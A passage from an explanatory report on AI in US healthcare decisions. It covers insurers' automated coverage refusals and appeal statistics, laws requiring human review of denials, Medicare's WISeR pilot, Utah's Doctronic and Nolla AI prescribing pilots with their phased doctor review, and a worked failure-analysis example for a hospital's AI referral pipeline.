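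*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, shows that the share of requests for care after hospital stays that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating parts of its review at the time, but the report can't separate the effect of the software from that of a change in policy. nH Predict also can't explain all of UnitedHealth's refusals, because evidence in the lawsuit indicates that naviHealth doesn't use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals. In June 2024 UnitedHealth refused 66% of requests for the former and 71% for the latter, according to MedCity News (2026), so banning the tool might change less than its critics expect.

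The lawsuit began in Minnesota in November 2023. The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two rest on UnitedHealth's statement to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A March order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose and use, the incentives of its care coordinators, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. The company doesn't have to disclose the source code, but the documents on incentives may be more useful, since the main dispute is about how much freedom the staff had to depart from a prediction.

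By August 2026 nobody had given a deposition on the facts. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs must move to certify a class by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Neither this court nor the one in California has decided whether an insurer's software led to wrongful refusals. Both cases depend heavily on the wording of plan documents, which an insurer could rewrite.

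### How many refusals are wrong

Critics often cite the share of refusals that insurers reverse on appeal. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. PALTmed (2026), a society for clinicians in such facilities, reports that 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests in June 2024. Patients or their clinics appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

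The 95% figure covers only refusals that were appealed. Of every 100 refusals, 18 led to an appeal, and insurers reversed about 17 of those. Nobody appealed the other 82, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if all 82 were correct, to about 99%, if all 82 were wrong.

The true figure probably lies well inside that range, but it's hard to say where. Clinics may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, which would make the unappealed refusals more often correct. But a confused patient with no family nearby may have an excellent case and never appeal. An insurer can also reverse a refusal because the clinic sent a missing document, in which case the original request was at fault, not the first review. And an insurer can uphold a refusal that was wrong, as Cigna did with the vitamin D test.

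Reversal rates are a poor way to compare insurers or types of care for the same reasons. MedCity News reports that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation hospitals. But they had refused far more of those requests, so a patient seeking that care could easily have been worse off. Insurers also decide the first appeal themselves, so an insurer that rejected more appeals would look more accurate.

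A better method would be for independent doctors to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about five percentage points.

### Who may refuse

American rules mostly respond to these problems by specifying who may refuse coverage. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions on each patient's circumstances and not rely on an algorithm that ignores them. Before an insurer refuses to cover care it considers unnecessary, a physician or other professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the refusal.

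California already required a competent licensed professional to make such refusals in the plans it regulates. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires AI tools to use the patient's own history, not only data about groups.

Texas went further in 2025. Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, quotes SB 815, under which an insurer may not use AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The state's insurance department can audit how insurers use such systems. The word "partly" is hard to apply. Software that only retrieves a patient's record probably doesn't make part of the decision, but software that marks a criterion as unmet arguably does if the reviewer accepts the mark without opening the record.

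The American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' organisation, adopted its own policies in June 2026. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* opposes autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for a physician's review. Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, adds that the AMA wants insurers to give doctors and patients the clinical logic, sources and version history of any tool used in refusing coverage. It also wants these tools audited every year and after any important change to the model, its data or the guidelines. The policies are not binding, and doctors have a financial interest in insurers paying for more care, but disclosure would still have helped the three Cigna plaintiffs.

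| | Who must make or review a refusal | What it says about software |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Physician or other professional with relevant expertise | Insurer must consider the individual's circumstances |
| California SB 1120 | Competent licensed physician or other professional | May not itself deny, delay or modify care |
| Texas SB 815 | Trained and qualified person | May not make any part of a refusal |
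| AMA policies (not law) | Physician with relevant expertise | Insurer should disclose its logic and version, and audit it yearly |

None of these sets a minimum time for the review or deals directly with targets like naviHealth's. Cigna could say that its medical directors made every refusal, and UnitedHealth already says this of its own. Naming a reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce refusals. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, reports that Humana refused 6.3% of nursing-facility requests in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024, five months after the Medicare Advantage rules took effect.

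Federal law overrides many state rules for Medicare Advantage, so two neighbours in Texas can have different protection depending on their insurance.

### Technology firms as reviewers for Medicare

The government's Medicare plan traditionally used little prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began testing more of it through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The test covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run until the end of 2031. The initial list had 17 items and services with a history of fraud or overuse, according to HIT Consultant. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that CMS has since delayed two of them.

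Technology firms run the reviews under Medicare's WISeR model. In Oklahoma, for example, Humata Health handles every request. A clinic can ask for authorisation before treatment or let the firm review the claim before Medicare pays, as DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026) explains. The firm's AI can support an approval, but a qualified clinician must make any refusal.

That clinician works for a firm with a direct interest in refusing. CMS pays the firms a percentage of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. If the share were 10%, a firm would earn up to $500 for refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. Kaizen Automation, a software vendor, reports that CMS will audit the firms and penalise slow replies, poor ratings from providers and excessive appeals.

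The penalties should discourage careless refusals, but a penalty based on appeals gives a firm a reason to refuse the patients who are least likely to appeal. The Senate subcommittee found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which refusals would lead to appeals. Independent checks of unappealed refusals would be a safer basis for the penalty.

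Few results are available so far. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization*, which summarises an April 2026 article, reports that hospitals have told Congress patients now wait longer for approval. Some delay was inevitable for services that previously needed no approval, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay. CMS doesn't appear to have published refusal rates, which would be more informative. The digital-rights group EFF has sued for records because the public knows little about the AI that the firms use. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that Senate Democrats have introduced a resolution to end the test.

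### Automating only the approvals

WISeR and the state laws point towards one-sided automation, in which software may approve a request but only a person may refuse it. This has a lot in its favour, because a wrong approval usually costs money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without care. Most requests are also straightforward, so automatic approval would spare patients a wait and leave reviewers more time for the difficult ones.

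But PxDx was already one-sided, because the software paid 94% of claims by itself and doctors signed only the refusals. Whether this design protects patients depends on what happens to the requests the software doesn't approve.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,000 meet its criteria. The software approves 8,000, including 100 that it shouldn't. The other 2,000 go to reviewers, and 1,100 of those meet the criteria. Suppose also that patients appeal refusals, and win, at the rates for nursing facilities. The table compares two groups of reviewers. One group spends 15 minutes on each request and wrongly refuses 5% of those that meet the criteria. The other signs a refusal for every request.

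| | Careful reviewers | Reviewers who sign at PxDx speed |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 500 hours | 40 minutes |
| Wrong refusals | 55 | 1,100 |
| Reversed on appeal | 9 | 188 |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 46 | 912 |

Careful review of all 10,000 requests would take 2,500 hours, so one-sided automation saves four fifths of the work without giving up human judgement on refusals. If reviewers sign everything, the same software produces 20 times as many wrong refusals. Appeals correct only 17% of them, because most patients don't appeal.

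The insurer also chooses how readily the software approves requests. The Senate subcommittee found that CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many requests. UnitedHealthcare tested an "auto authorization" model in 2021 that made reviews faster but also increased refusals. According to minutes of a company meeting, perhaps correctly, refusals rose because of evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed. The subcommittee also warned that staff may feel pressure to follow the software even if it can only approve requests, because they see only the requests it did not approve.

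Wrong approvals can do harm too. WISeR includes keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, which exposes patients to the risks of an operation with little prospect of benefit. Clinics could also learn which phrases trigger an automatic approval and add them to every request. Insurers should therefore have people check a random sample of approvals each month and exclude risky procedures from automatic approval.

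On balance, one-sided automation is a good default for routine, low-risk care. A regulator that allows it should monitor how many requests the software approves and how long reviewers spend on the rest. It should also put some clearly deserving requests in the reviewers' queue to see whether the reviewers approve them.

### A reviewer with nothing to gain

The loop should start when the clinic prepares the coverage request, because a wrong code or a missing page can cause a refusal several steps later. It should end when the patient gets the care or when someone independent of the insurer has confirmed the refusal. If it ended with the refusal letter, it would leave out patients who never appeal. The main point of intervention is the review before the insurer sends that letter.

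An insurer's medical directors have the training to judge most requests, but the insurer benefits when they refuse. The treating doctor knows the patient best but may earn a fee if the insurer approves. The best overseer for a disputed refusal is an outside doctor who receives the same payment whether they uphold or overturn it. Whoever chooses the outside doctors could still favour strict ones, so a regulator should assign the cases.

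Outside review of every refused $135 claim would cost more than the care. For small bills, the software could return a claim with a mismatched code to the clinic for correction before anyone refuses it. If the clinic confirms the code, the insurer should either pay or have a doctor read the record, because a doctor who signs a refusal without reading the record adds only the appearance of a review.

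For larger decisions, the reviewer should open the original record and give a reason that refers to the patient's own condition. The insurer shouldn't set targets for agreement with the software or for the number of refusals. It should also explain in the letter what the software contributed. Sullivan's notice left out both her wound care and the stairs at her home, and a reviewer who had to address them might have reached a different decision.

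Time matters most when the patient is already in a facility. Sullivan paid about $578 for each extra day while she appealed. If insurers had to keep paying until an outside doctor ruled, a three-day review of her case would have cost UnitedHealthcare about $1,700, and the company would have had a reason to make the review quick.

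## Prescriptions issued by AI in Utah

Several American rules let software approve payment for care but leave refusals to a person. Utah has been testing a similar division for prescriptions since January 2026. An AI system from Doctronic can renew a medicine that a patient already takes, and it passes uncertain requests to a doctor. A wrong approval is more dangerous here than in insurance, because the patient may take an unsuitable drug for up to three months. In the first phase, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but the state plans to remove that check in stages.

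Utah can run this test because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can suspend particular state rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has also authorised Legion Health and August AI to renew prescriptions, Nolla Health to treat acne and Expect Fitness to provide physical therapy.

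### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes the workflow chain in an attachment called Schedule B:

1. The patient creates an account on Doctronic's website, and an outside identity service confirms who they are.
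2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name on the label to the patient.
3. Doctronic looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a Utah-licensed clinician takes over.
4. The AI interviews the patient. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent blood tests.
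5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
6. The renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label that identifies it as AI-generated. A pharmacist who has doubts can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. A renewal costs $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

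The first three steps mainly confirm the patient's identity and that the prescription is real. Checking whether the drug is still suitable depends largely on the interview. A patient whose kidney function has declined since their last blood test may not know it, and would then tell the AI that nothing has changed.

### What the agreement excludes

The AI is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. It can renew only drugs on an approved list of about 190, and only a limited number of times before the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

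The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the agreement's list of drugs leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and doctors normally use periodic blood tests to check that patients are on a safe and effective dose of each. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding, alongside lower-risk products like vitamin D and melatonin, so the risk of a "routine renewal" can vary widely.

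### Counting to 250

Schedule B divides the review into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so there is a human in the loop. After that, renewals are delegated actions, which the AI sends directly to the pharmacy. Doctors review all of them afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, then 5% to 10% each month.

Published accounts disagree about how to count the first 250. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes them as the first 250 patients overall, while Dinsmore describes 250 renewals in each drug class. Both were correct at different times. According to the state's FAQ, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but an amendment now requires 250 in each medication group before that group can advance. The office must also approve the move.

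The amendment is a clear improvement. Under the old rule, the 250 renewals doctors reviewed could have included 150 for blood pressure drugs and three for blood thinners, and both groups would have advanced together. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If each class is a group that needs its own 250 reviews, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance.

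However, the new rule is weaker in one respect. Schedule B counted patients, whereas the FAQ counts prescriptions, and many people take several drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle as saying that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. If 250 prescriptions go to 100 patients, the reviewers learn about the health of only 100 people, and one patient's undisclosed kidney problem could affect several renewals.

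Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample in the second phase, but Schedule B requires doctors to review every renewal for the 1,000 patients in that phase.

### The rule of three

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors. The AI's true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes can easily get through 250 cases without one. If the error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as implausible if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three:

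**Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) ≈ 3 / n**

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share d, as in the formula for errors that reach patients, the rate of noticed errors is p × d. When reviewers notice no errors in n cases, the upper bound on that rate is 3/n, so the bound on the true error rate becomes 3 / (n × d). The last column below uses d = 0.35, the highest detection rate for any of the planted errors in the simulation with AI-drafted messages.

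| Cases with no error found | Reviewers notice all errors | Notice 70% | Notice 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

These are upper limits, and the true error rate may be much lower. But a hospital or regulator that relies on 250 cases without an error can rule out only error rates above about 1% to 3%. That may be good enough for drugs like antihistamines.

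The first two phases can reveal little about rare, severe harm. Suppose one automatic renewal in 5,000 leads to a major bleed. If each of the 1,250 patients in those phases had one renewal, the chance of seeing no major bleeds would be 78%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 5,000, doctors would need to review 15,000 renewals and find no major bleeds. If they sampled 10% of renewals, this would take 150,000 renewals, which would cause about 30 major bleeds if the true rate were one in 5,000.

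Reviewers may also miss harm that occurs after the prescription is issued. A doctor who reads the AI's interview with a patient can spot a poor decision, but detecting a bleed six weeks later requires asking the patient or checking hospital records.

The rule also requires the system to stay the same. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well be reasonable, but the count of clean cases should then start again, because the earlier ones came from a more cautious system.

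### Nolla's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's system assesses a patient's acne and can prescribe from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe oral drugs. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that some patients are already using it.

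| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription | Diagnose acne and start treatment |
| Drugs | About 190, including blood thinners | A few skin treatments |
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later review | 5% to 10% each month | A regular sample |

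Nolla's AI has the harder clinical task, because no doctor has already made the diagnosis. But a wrong skin cream usually causes only irritation or wasted time, and the patient can stop using it. Doctronic's AI only repeats a doctor's earlier decision, but a mistake with a blood thinner such as apixaban can be fatal. So it makes sense for Nolla to advance after fewer cases. If an AI made no errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be 3%, which is tolerable for acne creams but much too high for apixaban.

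Nolla's rules are stricter in other ways. According to the FAQ, two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and must never have missed one of its automatic exclusions "across hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first step at 100 patients. A severe adverse event returns the whole pilot to full prior review. Schedule B lists agreement with doctors among Doctronic's benchmarks but sets no minimum rate.

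The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. This reflects the office's experience with Doctronic, whose terms claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." The office proposed removing that claim.

### How often doctors agree

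The latest figures on Doctronic, published in May 2026, cover the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Out of 1,000 requests, the results would look like this:

- The AI recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor agreed with 655 and wanted more information about 65.
- A second doctor reviewed those 65 and would have approved about 43 of them. Neither doctor was satisfied with the other 22.
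- The AI passed 280 requests to a doctor. Doctors considered 193 of these referrals appropriate and 87 too cautious.

The agreement rate is 91% if only the first doctor counts, or 97% if either doctor's approval is enough. Under Nolla's 95% rule, Doctronic would fail by the first measure and pass by the second. The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the disagreements, which could only raise the rate. A second doctor might also have rejected some of the 655 approvals.

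Doctors may request more information even when the AI has made no error. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* explains that the doctors wanted items such as confirmatory laboratory results, and many of those results would probably have been normal. But if the AI had sent 1,000 renewals directly, about 30 would have gone to patients even though two doctors wanted more information first. Reviewing a 10% sample would catch about three of them.

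The doctors who produced these figures work for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something important, the doctors could easily have agreed with its decision. The state has started an independent review, which could check for such omissions by giving the reviewers the patients' full records.

About three months into the pilot, an update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious incidents and rated the disagreements between the AI and doctors as minor to moderate risk at most. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most benefits in later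 phases.

The pilot was still in its first phase in July 2026, and the company expected to move to automatic renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026). The pilot's initial term ran to October, and an extension requires a new decision by the state. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's wider experiment with AI prescribing and treatment.

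### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider side effects, new drug interactions, the dose and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on a poor treatment for years. The board also objected that it had learned of the pilot only after it launched.

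The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They said the board's role was advisory but invited it to review the data and future proposals. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

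The state had a good case against immediate suspension, because prior review gave patients in the first phase much of the protection the board wanted. But that protection depends on how carefully doctors read the AI's recommendations. In its reply, the state treated review as sufficient and did not answer the board's main concern, which applies most strongly to the later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made that point in June, writing that agreement rates alone don't show the AI is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

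Much ordinary practice also falls short of the board's standard. The May memorandum describes covering doctors who work through queues of renewal requests with little review of each one. Refusing a renewal can be risky too, since a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may stop treatment. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. That estimate covers every reason for missed doses, including cost and side effects, so easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths.

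A fair comparison would follow two groups of patients, one renewing prescriptions through the AI and one through ordinary clinics, and count missed doses and drug-related harm in each. Agreement between the AI and Doctronic's doctors can't show which group would do better on those outcomes.

### Whether the AI needs the patient's full record

Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed apixaban in March. It doesn't reliably show that a kidney test in April was abnormal, or that a specialist told the patient in May to stop taking the drug. The patient's EHR might show both. The May memorandum considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain that record, and sets out three options:

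| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| A | Obtain the patient's record or hold a free video visit before the AI can renew |
| B | Recommend one of these on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declines |
| C | Nothing new |

The office recommended B partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people who need the service most. The office also argued that other prescribers often work without full records. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give an emergency refill based on dispensing history alone. Finally, it argued that the approved drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a record matters most.

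The memorandum weakens the second argument by acknowledging that emergency doctors can examine the patient and that a local pharmacist may know them. It also concedes that a full record helps most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews. The third argument is weaker still, because Doctronic's list includes drugs that the memorandum uses to show why records are useful. Its examples of useful entries include kidney tests for patients on metformin, which is on the list, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in patients on certain antidepressants, several of which are also on it.

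For the riskiest drugs, the office proposed something close to option A. Before each renewal, patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer set questions about bleeding, other drugs and planned operations, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would also need current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salt balance, would need a recent blood test. The office also proposed dropping flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and the state has since removed it from the list.

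This drug-by-drug approach is better than one rule for all 190 drugs. Renewing an allergy tablet hardly justifies searching hospital records, but the AI shouldn't renew metformin without a recent kidney test result, whatever its source. If the patient can't provide one, a doctor could order a test and authorise a short supply in the meantime.

The loop should therefore start with the latest test results and the last clinician's decision about the drug, not with the photo of the bottle. It should end after the patient has taken the renewed medicine and somebody has checked for harm. If it ended at the pharmacy, a renewal would count as successful even if the patient later bled.

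### Who could oversee the renewals

| Possible overseer | What they see | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's doctor | The AI's interview and recommendation | One renewal | Works for the company selling it |
| Pharmacist | The prescription and dispensing history | One renewal | Little time and usually no test results |
| State AI office | Monthly reports and audits | The whole pilot | Relies on others for clinical judgement |
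| Licensing board | Data the state shares | Nothing directly | Its role is advisory |

Doctronic's doctors have the right training, and in the first phase they can block a renewal before it does harm. But the company gains when the AI can act without them. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, the $4 fee pays for 96 seconds of review, so careful review before a renewal probably loses money. This incentive is a reason for people outside the company to decide when the doctors' review can stop, even if the doctors are careful.

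According to the FAQ, each prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, who remains accountable, and the state leaves licensing standards "untouched". But under the agreement, the state won't enforce several professional conduct rules against a Doctronic doctor whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and the company must have malpractice insurance or insure itself. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet worked out whether a company behind such an AI is responsible as a doctor would be.

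Once prior review ends, the pharmacist is the only professional who sees every renewal before the patient takes the drug. Pharmacists know about interactions and doses, most don't work for Doctronic, and some will recognise the patient. In the error formula, they keep r, the share of cases reviewed, at 1 even when the company's doctors check only a tenth. Their ability to notice errors is less certain, because they see much the same dispensing history as the AI and both could miss the same abnormal kidney test. The state also says it designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, which gives them no extra time for checking.

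When a pharmacist does object, the case goes back to a doctor at Doctronic. It would also help to tell the original prescriber about each renewal, because they know why the patient takes the drug. Doctronic has the prescriber's details from the label, but Schedule B includes no step for informing them. An automatic message would cost almost nothing and would let a prescriber who had stopped the drug say so. Some prescribers will have retired or will ignore the message, so it can't replace the pharmacist.

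The state office is best placed to pause the whole pilot. Five AI specialists oversee the renewals, and none of them is a doctor, according to ABC News. The office consults outside clinicians, but it has to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and a delay that protects the public may hinder innovation. The licensing board has the clinical knowledge and no stake in the company, though its members belong to professions that would lose work to AI. The board shouldn't review individual renewals, but the state could require its consent before any drug group moves to the next phase. The FDA might also have authority over the pilot, since software that acts without a clinician can't use the exemption for decision support. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

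The best arrangement probably includes a pharmacist who can hold any renewal, an independent doctor who answers the pharmacist's questions and audits samples, and a state office that can reduce review only with the board's agreement.

### When to withdraw the doctor's check

The number of renewals that doctors approve in advance should depend on how much harm a mistake could cause. For skin creams, 100 may be enough. For blood thinners, no realistic pilot could show that severe harm is rare enough, so a doctor should keep approving those renewals in advance. Each class should also contain drugs of similar risk. The agreement puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban. If 200 of the first 250 renewals in that class were for aspirin, only 50 would be for the other drugs. Even if doctors found no errors in those 50, the error rate for the other drugs could still be as high as 6%.

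Before a group advances, the state should measure d, the share of errors the doctors catch, by planting errors among the requests, as a screening service could with old scans. One fictitious request might come from a patient on a blood thinner who mentions black stools, a possible sign of bleeding. If the doctors catch 28 of 40 such requests, d is about 0.7, and 250 cases with no errors found support an upper bound of 1.7% on the error rate, rather than the 1.2% that would apply if doctors caught every error. A detection rate of 35% would be a reason to fix the review before relaxing it.

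Checks made after a renewal should come soon enough to help the patient. If doctors review a sample at the end of each month, the average renewal is about 15 days old, and the patient has used half of a 30-day supply. Reviewing the same number of cases weekly would reduce the average delay to three or four days. The sample should also include more of the riskier drugs, since a random 5% will consist mostly of the drugs patients renew most often.

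Finally, somebody should contact patients after the first automatic renewals in each group. If 1,000 people a month renewed this way, five-minute calls to all of them would take 83 hours. Calls to the 100 on the riskiest drugs would take a little over eight hours, and could reveal a fall, a bleed or a hospital stay that neither the AI's interview nor the pharmacy's records would show.

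## Designing oversight for a hospital's referral process: a worked example

Utah's AI office decided how doctors should check Doctronic's renewals, but a hospital that links several AI tools together has to design its own oversight. Referrals make a good example because they combine office work with clinical judgement. A GP writes to the hospital asking for a specialist to see a patient, and someone there decides how soon. The hospital in this example is invented, and all its figures are illustrative.

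The hospital receives 400 referrals each working day. Technology Record's *UK health trust adopts Virtual Workforce* describes an English hospital trust with the same volume, about 2,000 a week, and Healthcare Management's *Digital workers help trust beat backlog with speedy appointment booking* reports more than 136,000 a year at another. Both trusts use software robots, programs that operate other software as a clerk would, by opening and filling in forms.

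### From the letter to the appointment

1. A clerk scans the referral letter.
2. Text extraction software turns the scanned pages into text.
3. A language model reads the text and sorts the referral as urgent (an appointment within two weeks) or routine (about 20 weeks).
4. A software robot books the first suitable appointment.
5. Another program sends the patient a letter with the date and instructions.

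On a typical day the model sorts 40 referrals as urgent and 360 as routine. Four of the 360 should have been urgent.

Suppose one of the four is a 74-year-old woman with giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause sudden blindness. Her GP describes a new headache on the first page and blurred vision on the second, but the scanner feeds both pages through together and records only the first. The model therefore receives only the headache and classifies her referral as routine. The robot then books a routine appointment and the letter reaches the right address, so every step after the scan has worked as designed.

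In many hospitals a clinician would have read that letter. NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway* describes the usual system, in which a specialist reads every referral, including 16,000 a year for gastroenterology at NHS Lothian. At Berkshire Healthcare, an NHS trust, the robot starts only after a clinician has decided what the patient needs. If a model makes that decision instead, no qualified person reads the letter.

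### Finding the failures in advance

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a process could fail before it does. A team takes each step in turn, lists the ways it could go wrong, and works forward to the effect on the patient. Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from a bad outcome back to its possible causes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) draws this distinction. According to *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, the team rates each failure on severity, occurrence and detectability. It usually scores each from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores:

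**Risk number = severity × occurrence × detectability**

A high detectability score means the failure is hard to notice before it does harm.

| Step | Failure | Effect on the patient | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Page missing | Nobody sees an urgent symptom | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Text extraction | Key word misread | Model sorts the wrong facts | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
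| Model | Urgent sorted as routine | Waits months | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| Model | Routine sorted as urgent | Takes another patient's urgent slot | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |
| Robot | No appointment booked | Waits for a date that doesn't exist | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Letter | Not sent, wrong or unreadable | Misses the appointment | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

The model's error has the highest number, but a missing page, a missing booking and a failed letter come close. The last two happen after the model has finished, so checking its output can't reveal them.

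Real hospitals have had similar failures. *Failing to communicate*, a report by HSSIB, England's health safety investigators, describes a scan request system that did not connect to the hospital's booking system. It also describes the lack of any way to spot when nobody had made a follow-up appointment. At Berkshire Healthcare, moving a referral between systems created a dummy appointment, which could send the patient wrong details unless staff cancelled it quickly. In another case HSSIB investigated, a hospital wrote in English to the parents of a Romanian child about a scan under general anaesthetic, because its booking system couldn't produce letters in any other language.

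A daily count would catch many of these failures with little effort. The number of referrals received should equal the number sorted, the number with an appointment and the number of patients sent a letter. If 400 arrive and the robot books 397, somebody looks for the other three. This could lower the detectability score for a missing booking from 9 to 2, and its risk number from 216 to 48.

The count should use confirmations from the receiving system wherever possible. Patient Safety Learning's *Systematic process to determine clinical harm from delayed communication* (2022) summarises a case in which a fault between two record systems stopped 58,521 clinic letters from reaching GPs electronically. The fault lasted four months and affected 27.9% of letters. Comparing letters written with letters received would have revealed the gap within days.

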